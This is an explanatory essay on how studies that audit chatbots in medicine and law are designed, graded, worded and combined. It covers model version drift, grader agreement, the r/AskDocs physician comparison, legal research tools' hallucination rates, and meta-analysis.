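A release date shows how old a model is only if the model's name always refers to the same version. In 2023 many users thought GPT-4 was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by giving the same tasks to the March and June 2023 builds of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

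Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the results showed a change in behaviour, not necessarily a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March build nearly always answered "prime" and the June build nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer, and a test of only composite numbers would have shown a large improvement. The programming score dropped largely because the June build wrapped its code in extra formatting, which the test counted as a failure. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and found that accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

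The models are long out of date, but both sides' points still apply to audits. Models with the same product name gave very different results three months apart, so a score for "GPT-4" needed to specify the snapshot or at least the date. A lower score also didn't necessarily mean that the model had lost knowledge. If the urologists' graders took off marks for long replies, an update that made the chatbot wordier would lower its average without changing its knowledge of kidney stones.

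One name can also cover two models at the same time. Iacono notes that requests to Claude Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards could go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its own set of tests. Anthropic's safeguards on these models cover biology as well as hacking, so a medical audit could trigger them too. Its results for "Claude Fable 5" might then include replies from both models, which are five points apart on Epoch's index.

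### Distance from the frontier and distance from the truth

A study of an old model can still be right about chatbots in general. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this. They measured how far the tested models were from the frontier, but didn't check whether a newer model would have changed any paper's result. If GPT-4o already gave good advice about calcium, its successors probably do too. A better model will still lose some of the same marks if two specialists disagree about what the guideline requires.

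One of their tests supports the objection a little. If old models were the main reason for unfavourable verdicts, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind than papers with positive ones. They found no sign of this. After adjusting for field, year and journal, the difference was −0.29 points (95% interval −0.79 to 0.20). A newer model might still have succeeded where an older one failed, because even a small improvement might have reversed a negative conclusion. Also, a language model labelled the conclusions as positive or negative, and it agreed only moderately well with human coders.

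Iacono separates the age of a model from what he calls *claim currency*, the extent to which a conclusion still has support after models and products have changed. A paper usually makes several claims, and some go out of date faster than others.

Scores, rankings and statements about what chatbots can't do go out of date quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that Iacono gives as an example, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher on a set of professional health tasks than GPT-5.5, released eleven weeks earlier in 2026. Companies often change the prompts and tools between such tests too, so the gains may not come from the model alone. Claims about refusals, speed and cost can go out of date even sooner, since a company can change those without releasing a new model.

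Evidence that a chatbot can do something tends to stay true longer than evidence that it can't. When ChatGPT beat 91% of students on a college microeconomics test in 2023, the result showed that a student could cheat with a chatbot, and better models have strengthened that conclusion. If it had scored at the level of guessing, the result would have been out of date within a year or two. A success can also go out of date, because an update can make a model refuse a question it used to answer.

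Findings about patterns of error may stay true longer than exact scores do. Bedi and colleagues found that models did worse when the right option was removed from the list, and that scores dropped least for models that reasoned step by step. The size of the drop has probably changed since 2025, but newer models could well still earn part of their exam score by recognizing the right option. In such cases, Iacono suggests retesting a few representative failures, which takes much less work than repeating the whole study.

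Findings about people usually change more slowly. Whether patients trust a confident reply, or students learn less when a chatbot does their homework, depends partly on human habits that don't change with each release. But Iacono cautions that people were also reacting to the model, and patients might trust a chatbot less if it admitted when it was unsure. Nobody has tested his proposed ranking against repeated studies.

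Some conclusions don't depend on which model was tested. Martínez showed that GPT-4 placed in the "top 10%" on the bar exam because it was compared with February candidates, many of whom had already failed once. GPT-4 is obsolete, but the same comparison would be just as misleading for Claude Fable 5.2.

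## How the answers are graded

Two specialists who had a national guideline to refer to gave the urologists' chatbot an average score of 4.2. Other graders, or the same two applying a stricter standard, could have scored the same 30 replies very differently. Exams avoid most of this problem because they come with an answer key. Researchers who don't use an exam have to decide what the right answer is, how to score the replies, who should grade them and whom to compare the chatbot with.

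### Where the right answer comes from

The urologists were unusual in having a guideline to grade against. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of chatbot health advice, and in 89 of them (65%) the researchers judged the replies by their own opinion alone. Only 21 studies (15%) used clinical guidelines. A few relied on a textbook, a reference database or published research, and 14 didn't report what they had used.

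An expert's opinion can be a good reference answer, but nobody else can check it. If the urologists mark a reply about calcium as wrong and another urologist disagrees, no document can settle the matter. Some of the 89 studies also asked about things that no guideline covers, such as how kind a reply sounds, so not all of them could have used a guideline as the reference.

Graders can disagree even when they follow a guideline. Suppose the guideline recommends that patients drink enough to pass 2.5 litres of urine a day, and the chatbot tells them to drink 2 litres of water. One grader might accept this as roughly right, while another might mark it wrong because patients lose some water as sweat and would fall short of the target.

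Some researchers have no reference answer and compare one model's replies with another's. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a review of how people grade medical answers, counts 29 studies (20%) that did this. This shows which chatbot the graders preferred, but that chatbot may still give poor advice.

### Scales and graders

A scale from 1 to 5 gives graders more choice than right or wrong, but the average can hide a dangerous answer. If the urologists gave fifteen 5s, ten 4s, two 3s, two 2s and one 1, the average would be 4.2. An abstract that reported only that average would leave out the reply graded 1, which could harm a patient.

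Graders also use scales differently, so one specialist's 4 may be another's 3, especially if nobody has written down what each number means. Huo and colleagues found that 18 of the 137 studies they reviewed (13%) described a standard grading process or any training for the graders. Forty studies didn't report how many graders they had.

Using more graders and averaging their grades reduces the effect of one who is unusually harsh. It does not correct for a preference they all share, such as a liking for long, well-organised replies.

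### How far graders agree

When two people grade the same replies separately, the researchers can check whether they agree. Suppose each of the two urologists marks the 30 replies as acceptable or not:

| | Second urologist: acceptable | Second urologist: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First urologist: acceptable | 24 | 2 |
| First urologist: not acceptable | 2 | 2 |

The two graders agree on 26 of 30 replies, or 87%. But each accepts 26 replies and rejects 4, so they would often agree even if they graded without reading. If they accepted and rejected at random at those rates, both would accept a reply 75.1% of the time ((26/30)²) and both would reject it 1.8% of the time ((4/30)²), which makes 76.9% agreement.

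Cohen's kappa, which Gringras and Salahshoor also used to compare their sorting models, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.867 − 0.769) / (1 − 0.769) ≈ 0.42.

Suppose the chatbot had been worse, and the urologists had both accepted 13 replies, both rejected 13 and disagreed on the same 4. They would still agree on 87%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.73. Researchers often call a kappa above about 0.6 substantial. A low kappa can mean that the graders disagree a lot or that nearly all the replies were good, so a paper should give both kappa and the plain percentage. For scales with several steps, weighted kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

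High agreement between graders doesn't make the grades right. Two urologists who trained in the same hospital may share an outdated view of calcium and give identical grades.

### Whether graders know who wrote the reply

*Blinding* means hiding from the graders who or what wrote each reply. It matters most when a study compares a chatbot with people, because graders may have opinions about chatbots. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025), online participants rated replies to patients' questions as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, whether or not one had. The highest empathy ratings went to chatbot replies that the researchers had presented as a physician's.

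Only 16 of the 137 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed (12%) described any blinding. Some of the others may not have needed it, since all the answers in a study of a single chatbot come from the same source.

Removing the names from answers may not hide which ones a chatbot wrote. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on drug treatment, three graders with different levels of experience tried to identify the chatbot's replies. Two of them recognised all 70, and the third recognised 69. The median length was 186 words for the chatbot's replies and 77 for the physicians', so length alone would have been a strong clue. Researchers can at least ask graders to guess who wrote each answer and report how often they were right.

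### Comparing the chatbot with people

A score of 83% is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would get on the same questions. Most studies don't report a human score. Of the 246 radiology papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed, 47 (19.1%) compared the model with human readers. Only 20 of the 47 stated whether the readers were blind to the data, and how. This matters because a radiologist who has already seen the final diagnosis will look more accurate than one who hasn't.

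Models did better than people in 33% of the 1,046 direct comparisons that Chen and colleagues counted. The other 67% may include ties, so people didn't necessarily do better in all of those. Fewer than a quarter of their clinical studies could have included a direct comparison, even if each comparison came from a different study.

The 33% is an average over very different comparisons, because the result depended on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. Beating first-year students on exam questions counts as much as beating consultants on real patients' records, so 33% is not the odds that a model will beat a particular specialist.

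Scores depend on the conditions as well as on who is answering. A doctor with five minutes and no reference books will do worse than the same doctor with an hour and a library.

### Physicians and ChatGPT on a public forum

The best-known comparison between doctors and a chatbot is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). It used questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people post medical questions and volunteers answer them. Moderators check the credentials of volunteers who say they are health professionals. The researchers drew 195 questions at random from October 2022, each with a reply from a verified physician. In late December they gave each question to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, in a new session.

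Five licensed health professionals graded the replies, with three graders for each question. The researchers showed them the question with both replies in random order, after removing giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". They chose the better reply and rated both for quality and empathy from 1 to 5. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
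|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Average quality (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.65 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The researchers' interval for the preference, 75.0% to 81.8%, is about what 585 independent judgements would give. The judgements weren't independent, because three people judged each pair of replies, but even if the three had always agreed, the interval would widen only to about 73% to 84%.

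The study was also more careful than most. The questions came from real people, and the graders worked blind. (Huo and colleagues, who include this study in their review, report that no study put replies in random order, but Ayers and colleagues did, so that zero is wrong.)

The main criticism concerns length and tone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, James Davenport of the University of Bath argued that the graders must have recognized ChatGPT's replies by their length and style. Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh said that without a control for length, nobody could know whether the graders were judging style or content.

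In two of the published examples, all three graders preferred ChatGPT's reply to the physician's. In the first, a person had swallowed a toothpick. The physician replied that it had probably passed into the intestines, while ChatGPT said that, without symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through. Davenport thought the physician's reply was more accurate. In the second, a person had hit their head on a metal bar. The graders rated the physician's reply higher on average for quality (4.67 against 4.33) but ChatGPT's higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33), so at least in this case their preference seems to have followed tone.

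Ayers and colleagues examined the effect of reply length. When they kept only the longer half of the physicians' replies, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4%, and with the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. These still weren't comparisons of equal length, because the longest quarter of the physicians' replies starts at about 62 words, and three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168.

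A later study tried to fix this. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, took 200 questions about cancer from the same forum and told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average. Six cancer and palliative care specialists graded the replies:

| | Average length (words) | Quality | Empathy |
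|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.62 |

Claude often exceeded the length limit and scored highest. GPT-4 roughly kept to the limit and still scored half a point higher than the physicians on quality, so length probably explains a good part of the chatbots' lead but not all of it. GPT-3.5, the model that Ayers and colleagues had tested, led the physicians by 0.87 points in their study and by 0.25 here. The two gaps are only roughly comparable because the questions and graders were different. On medical accuracy alone, GPT-3.5 was not significantly ahead.

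The second criticism is that forum replies are a weak standard. The physicians were volunteers writing short public notes to strangers whose records they couldn't see. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) pointed out that the doctors wrote as people do on Reddit, and that nobody had asked ChatGPT to do the same. Nello Cristianini, also at Bath, was less critical in the Science Media Centre's collection. He thought the comparison fair in that the doctors and the chatbot had the same information, but noted that answering a written question with text is natural for ChatGPT and not for a doctor.

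Repeating the test on Reddit doesn't answer this criticism, because the chatbots are still compared with what doctors write there. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reproduced the result with members of the public as graders, which deals with the complaint that only professionals had judged the replies. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used ten separate criteria instead of one grade for quality. The physicians' replies did worse than the chatbots' on nine of the ten. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which used real-world counselling on drug treatment, found instead that physicians outperformed ChatGPT, but its graders knew which replies were the chatbot's and may have marked them down for it.

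There is good evidence that health professionals and the public prefer a chatbot's reply to a doctor's short forum post, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot gives better medical advice. Ayers and colleagues didn't ask their graders to check accuracy separately, and the graders were also co-authors, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased the grading.

### Errors in legal research tools

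Lawyers have worried most about *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. The worry began in earnest in 2023, when a New York lawyer cited cases in court that ChatGPT had invented. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) measured how often general-purpose models hallucinate on legal questions by checking their answers against an existing database. The average rates ranged from 58% to 82%.

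Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for hallucinations. When a lawyer asks a question, the software searches a database of cases and statutes for relevant documents and passes them to a model along with the question. The model writes an answer that cites those documents, and no longer has to rely on what it retained from training. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, claimed that this cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

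Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims. Several of them had worked on *Large Legal Fictions*. They wrote or collected 202 queries of four types and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made the products look bad:

| Type of query | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A question from a bar exam course |
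| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether federal courts in one region make employers accommodate a disability that affects commuting |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular court opinion |

Graders first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. An answer with any false statement was incorrect, but a true answer that covered only part of the question was correct. They then checked the citations in the correct answers. An answer was *grounded* if its sources supported it, *misgrounded* if they didn't, and *ungrounded* if it cited nothing for its main points. Incorrect answers and misgrounded answers both counted as hallucinations. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete, and correct, grounded answers counted as accurate.

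The US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage under *Obergefell v. Hodges*. An answer that states this and cites *Obergefell* counts as accurate, but one that states it and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, counts as a hallucination, even though it states the law correctly.

Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth, who hadn't seen their grades, regraded a random 48 answers. The two sets of grades matched on 85.4% of those answers, with a kappa of 0.77, which is good for a task that involves reading cases.

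These are the results for the three legal products. The last column leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the others:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

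GPT-4, working without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the third column but is the least reliable of the three in the last column, because it left most queries without a complete answer. The last column is the relevant one for a lawyer who gets an answer from the tool.

The products described real cases wrongly more often than they invented cases. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* when the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described one California decision as good law while citing the case that overturned it. A lawyer can catch an invented case in seconds by looking it up, but has to read a real one to find this kind of error.

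Long replies helped ChatGPT when graders chose the answer they liked better, but hurt Westlaw when graders looked for any mistake. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same rate of errors per word, about 26% of them would have contained an error. By that rough estimate, length accounts for about half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

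Thomson Reuters had grounds to object to the first version of the study, from spring 2024. It included Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research, the company's tool for searching cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on practical guides by the company's own lawyers, so it was bound to struggle with questions about case law. Magesh and colleagues reply that they had asked for access to the other product three times and that the company had refused. It granted access after the first results came out. They ran the same queries on AI-Assisted Research in late May, and its hallucination rate was nearly twice that of the product they had already tested. (Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the university's own summary, puts it slightly higher, at over 34%.)

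The companies also use the word "hallucination" differently. Another Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues read as a promise that the linked documents exist. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it cited a real opinion by a different judge. That citation would keep the promise because the opinion exists. They argue that a tool could also keep it by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

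"Hallucination-Free?" defines hallucination strictly in places. It counts an answer that relies on an overruled case as misgrounded, though such a case can still give a lawyer a useful start. It also uses deliberately hard queries, and doesn't present 17% or 33% as the share of everyday questions that go wrong. The results do refute the claim that hallucinations had gone away.

The rates are now more than two years old. LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the test, and Magesh and colleagues say their results may not apply to it. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat the study with caution because it appears to have tested older versions of the products. Updated rates for the same products are hard to find. Better models have probably helped Westlaw's tool more than Lexis+ AI, because reasoning errors contributed to 61% of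 Westlaw's hallucinations but only 28% of Lexis+ AI's. The most common cause for Lexis+ AI was a search that found the wrong documents (47%), and a better model doesn't necessarily improve the search.

### Ten replies and three scores

The same disagreement over definitions can arise in any field. Suppose the urologists ask their chatbot ten questions and tell it to cite a guideline in each reply. The table shows how three sets of graders would mark the replies. The lenient graders ask only whether the main advice is right. The second set uses Magesh and colleagues' categories. The strict graders accept a reply only if it is right in every detail, complete and properly sourced.

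| Replies | What the graders find | Lenient | Magesh and colleagues | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right and complete, and the guideline supports it | Correct | Accurate | Correct |
| 2 | Right and properly sourced, but leaves out a point | Correct | Accurate | Wrong |
| 2 | Right, but cites nothing | Correct | Incomplete | Wrong |
| 1 | Right, but the cited guideline is about something else | Correct | Hallucinated | Wrong |
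| 1 | Right main advice with one false detail | Correct | Hallucinated | Wrong |
| 1 | Wrong main advice, citing a real guideline | Wrong | Hallucinated | Wrong |
| **Score** | | **90%** | **50%** | **30%** |

The same chatbot answers could correctly be scored at 90%, 50% or 30%, depending on the grading criteria. Their hallucination rate would be 30% under Magesh and colleagues' definition, but zero if only invented sources counted as hallucinations.

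Each definition suits some purpose. A patient who wants to know whether to give up milk mainly needs the right advice, while a doctor writing a leaflet needs every detail and source to be accurate. Neither can tell from a single percentage in an abstract which definition the graders used. If a study published each reply with its grade, readers could recount by the definition that suits them. Magesh and colleagues did this for a random half of their queries and kept the other half private, so that later tests can include questions that no model has seen.

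## How the conclusions are worded and repeated

A study's conclusion can be worded more broadly than its results support. The urologists wrote in their abstract that AI can give accurate information about kidney stones. They could have written that gpt-5.4-mini, tested on 4 May 2026 with low reasoning effort and no web search, gave good replies to 25 of their 30 questions about kidney stones.

The shorter sentence also covers smaller and larger models from the same company, every model from Google and Anthropic, other settings, questions the urologists didn't ask and every date after 4 May. The study provides no evidence about any of these. Some of the broader claim is probably true, since a better model is unlikely to do much worse on calcium, but that is a guess the study didn't test.

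Positive and negative claims also need different evidence. "AI can't do this" is a claim about every model, so one success by any model refutes it, and that same success is enough to make "AI can do this" literally true. But few people read the positive claim literally. A patient who reads that AI gives accurate advice about kidney stones will assume that this includes the free chatbot on their phone.

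Some general claims are fair. For example, Akimitsu found that an irrelevant passage lowered nearly every model's score, which supports a claim about language models in general, at least for 2026.

### How many abstracts generalise

A *class-level claim* is a conclusion about "AI" or "chatbots" in general that is based on tests of particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make one (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). They gave DeepSeek's model each paper's title and abstract and used it to classify the conclusion as being about the model tested or about language models as a class. It labelled about 42% of the abstracts as class-level.

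The estimate is higher than 42% because the software missed some class-level claims. Gringras and Salahshoor each coded a sample of papers without seeing the other's answers. On the 177 papers that both thought belonged in the survey, they agreed on this question with a kappa of 0.76, just above the minimum of 0.75 they had set in advance. A language model then settled their disagreements under Gringras's direction, although they had planned to use an independent third person. Measured against the settled answers, the software caught about 75% of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts.

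Suppose 525 of 1,000 abstracts make a class-level claim. The software would find about 394 of them and wrongly include 24 of the other 475, for a total of 418, or 42%. The correction in effect reverses this calculation to estimate the true share from the software's count.

The corrected figure is 50.2% if one coder's answers are treated as correct and 58.6% if the other's are. Only two papers in the sample came from outside the five main fields, and leaving all such papers uncorrected gives 48.5%. "About half" is a fair summary of these figures.

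About half of abstracts generalise, but some may have good reason to. The coding treats a paper that tested ten leading models the same as one that tested GPT-4o mini, as long as both conclude something about "LLMs". Gringras and Salahshoor's stricter count includes only papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier on Epoch's index (about one generation), used a bare or undescribed set-up, and drew a conclusion about LLMs as a class with no human comparison. All three problems were present in 8.9% of 8,921 papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning. If either a conclusion about LLMs as a class or a missing human comparison is enough for the third problem, the share rises to 36.8%.

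Class-level claims are also becoming more common. The odds that an abstract makes one rise by a factor of 1.23 a year (95% interval 1.19 to 1.27), or about five percentage points a year when roughly half of abstracts make one. This estimate uses the software's uncorrected labels, but the share also rose among hand-coded papers, from 42.4% of those from 2022 to 2024 to 59.9% of those from 2025 and 2026. The software was about equally accurate in both periods, so a change in its errors doesn't explain the rise. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that early authors wrote about ChatGPT as a novelty and named it, while later authors saw it as one of many similar products.

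Authors often hedge their claims. Lai and colleagues counted 837 claims and 693 caveats in 229 studies of language models that help with systematic reviews, and two-thirds of the claims were weakly worded. Study authors claimed that a model was ready for practical use in 47.5% of the tasks, nearly always with a qualification. But a hedge usually makes a claim less certain without narrowing what it covers. For example, "LLMs may help clinicians" is cautious but still covers every LLM.

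### Whether critical papers test older models

Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would be the ones that tested weak models, and they registered this prediction before doing their analysis. Someone who thinks academics underrate AI might suspect the same.

In their adjusted comparison, the models in critical and favourable papers were about equally far behind the frontier. A cruder calculation that ignored differences between journals even put the critical papers' models 0.77 points closer to it on Epoch's index, with an interval that excludes zero. So the data don't support the idea that critical papers test older models than favourable ones do.

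The test has weaknesses that could hide a real difference. Random errors in the software's labels tend to shrink any gap between groups, and the labels' kappa against the settled human answers was 0.72, below the 0.75 the plan required. Gringras and Salahshoor also left out two factors they had planned to adjust for, the type of institution where the authors worked and the type of venue. Besides using an old model, authors who expect a chatbot to fail could choose harder questions or grade more strictly, and this comparison would miss both.

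### Why people write them

A chatbot audit like the urologists' takes a few hours of specialists' time and perhaps a few dollars of computing, and it needs no patients or laboratory. More than three-quarters of the clinical studies that Chen and colleagues counted used exam-style tasks or invented cases.

De Wynter (2024), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, describes similar conditions in AI research. Models are easy to get, a single prompt may be enough to solve a problem, and chatbots speed up the writing. Researchers also feel pressure to keep up, and the media and funders pay close attention. He examined more than 2,000 works from 2020 to 2024, mostly with the help of GPT-4o. Of these, 57% claimed to beat all earlier results, but only about a quarter of those making the claim included a statistical test. This fits his account of researchers working in a hurry, but he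 chose heavily cited works, most of them not audits, and he didn't measure the researchers' motives.

Professions also want to know how chatbots do on their own subject. *ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models in Medical Education*, a 2024 review, found more than 145 studies in 80 journals within a year. Most asked whether ChatGPT could pass medical exams, and many appeared in specialty journals such as the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. Only five appeared in medical education journals that the reviewers considered reputable, and the reviewers called the exam studies' contribution to that field "questionable". A gastroenterologist might still want to know how ChatGPT does on a gastroenterology exam, even if experts on teaching learn little from it.

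When papers on AI filled much of a volume of the *Turkish Journal of Anaesthesiology and Reanimation*, Alanoğlu, Tulgar and colleagues (2025) wrote in an editorial, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, that this reflected changing priorities within the specialty and not editorial direction. That is the journal's own account, and editors still choose what to accept. Some early journal policies on ChatGPT dealt with its use in writing papers. The editor-in-chief of *Science*, quoted in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, ruled out ChatGPT as an author and banned its text from papers. Policies that reject studies simply for being chatbot audits are hard to find.

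None of this explains why authors write "AI" when they mean GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that authors may believe one model represents the rest, copy the usual style of abstracts, or want attention. They didn't try to find out which, and they left open how much cost and access affect the choice of model. Surveying authors would be a first step toward finding out.

### Obsolete on arrival, or early warnings

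In March 2026, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, asked in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* why anyone should care whether an obsolete GPT beats an obsolete Gemini. By the time a paper comes out, companies have probably replaced both models, and the old ranking may not hold for the new ones. He thinks the same about papers showing that one prompt works better than another.

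He sees some value in testing several models, because the best score shows roughly how close a problem is to being solved. He is most interested in failures that all the models share, because these may come from the technology and not from one company's product. He adds that people who say a newer model has fixed a problem need evidence for that too. This is a fair answer to the common complaint that a study used old models, since the result might have changed but only a new test can show that it has.

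Reiter's main example is an Oxford University study in which members of the public used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ for health advice. He calls it one of the best papers he had recently read. A month earlier, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* had used the same study as an example of research that is out of date when it appears. Axios cited Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, who had pointed out that the study covered only those three models. OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Both views can be right, because Roose's point counts against using the study's scores as a guide to current chatbots, while Reiter values the study for showing that people struggled to explain their situation to all three models.

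Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, defended independent studies, saying the only other checks on AI systems are inside the companies that make them. Her argument holds even for a study of an old model, because a published failure gives regulators, customers and the company something specific to ask about. Finlayson also said companies spend their time on models that respond to "observed problems". If so, an audit may go out of date partly because a company acted on it. No one has measured how often that happens.

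The other defence is that professions learn from audits how these tools fail. A reviewer for LLRX, a legal research website, took this view of the study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. The reviewer was wary of the study's age but valued it for showing that lawyers must check everything the tools produce.

### From a paper to an ethics opinion

The wording of a result can change as other people repeat it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted an early study's abstract, which put ChatGPT "at or near the passing threshold" on the US medical licensing exam and suggested that "large language models" might help with medical education and perhaps clinical decisions. A later review on rare disorders, *Innovations in Medicine*, makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT passed the exam and so showed that it could meet "high professional standards", though the reviewers may have had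 a different study in mind.

Gringras and Salahshoor worry that class-level claims spread from abstracts into news stories and then policy, but they give only an imaginary example. Magesh and colleagues' study provides a real one, which can be traced from the paper to professional rules.

The study's abstract names the three products and reports that they hallucinate between 17% and 33% "of the time". It already omits that the queries were deliberately hard.

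Stanford HAI, the university institute that publicised the work, used the headline "Legal Models Hallucinate in 1 out of 6 (or More) Benchmarking Queries", which leaves out the product names but makes clear that the queries came from a test. The news site The Decoder left out the test as well. Its headline was "AI legal assistants are making mistakes in one out of six cases", which a lawyer could easily read as an everyday error rate. Law360, a trade publication, rounded up to "Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate", although 17% is closer to one in six. Its article included a reply from LexisNexis's chief product officer, who said the company's own data suggested a much lower rate. All three articles name the companies, so the detail is missing mainly from the headlines.

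In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its ethics guidance on generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026), the opinion cites the study and its range of 17% to 33%. But it also advises that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. Four months later, the Mississippi Bar repeated that advice word for word in its *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) and told lawyers to "trust but verify".

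The ABA's advice has some basis, because Magesh and colleagues found that the legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. But even a rate at the lower end of the range is a poor reason to check less, especially when many of the errors were wrong descriptions of real cases. The National Law Review article makes a similar objection, and adds that past experience with a tool is weak evidence because companies keep changing their tools. The article's own evidence has the same weakness, since in May 2026 it still relied on rates measured in spring 2024.

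The study's finding about the type of error has held up better than its percentage. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, which LLRX notes came out after the study. The cases cited in the brief were real, but the court held that this didn't excuse the lawyer for failing to check what they said.

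## Whether the results can be combined

Most audits are too small to settle much alone, but fifty studies of 30 questions each add up to 1,500 questions. The standard way to combine separate studies in medicine is *meta-analysis*, which calculates a weighted average of their results. It works well when the studies measured nearly the same thing. If ten hospitals test the same dose of a blood-pressure drug against a dummy pill, their results will differ slightly by chance, and the average is a better estimate than any single result. The same formulas can average the results of chatbot audits, but the audits differ in their models, questions, prompts and graders, which makes the average harder to interpret.

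### How the averaging works

Suppose there are k studies, and study i got a score of pᵢ on nᵢ questions. The variance that comes from testing on one set of questions and not another is

vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ.

The simplest method, the *fixed-effect model*, assumes that all the studies measured the same true score and that their results differ only by chance. Each study gets a weight of wᵢ = 1/vᵢ, so more precise studies count for more, and the average is Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ.

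To check that assumption, researchers calculate

Q = Σwᵢ(pᵢ − average)².

If only chance separated the studies, Q would come out at around k − 1. A much larger Q points to *heterogeneity*, meaning real differences between the studies. The statistic I² expresses the excess as a share of the total:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q.

At 0%, chance could explain all the variation. People usually call anything above 75% high.

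The *random-effects model* allows for real differences. It assumes that each study has a true score of its own, and that these true scores scatter around an overall mean with a variance of τ² (tau squared), the *between-study variance*. A common estimate is

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ).

The weights become 1/(vᵢ + τ²). When τ² is much larger than the vᵢ, all the weights are nearly equal, so an audit of 100 questions counts for almost as much as one of 3,000.

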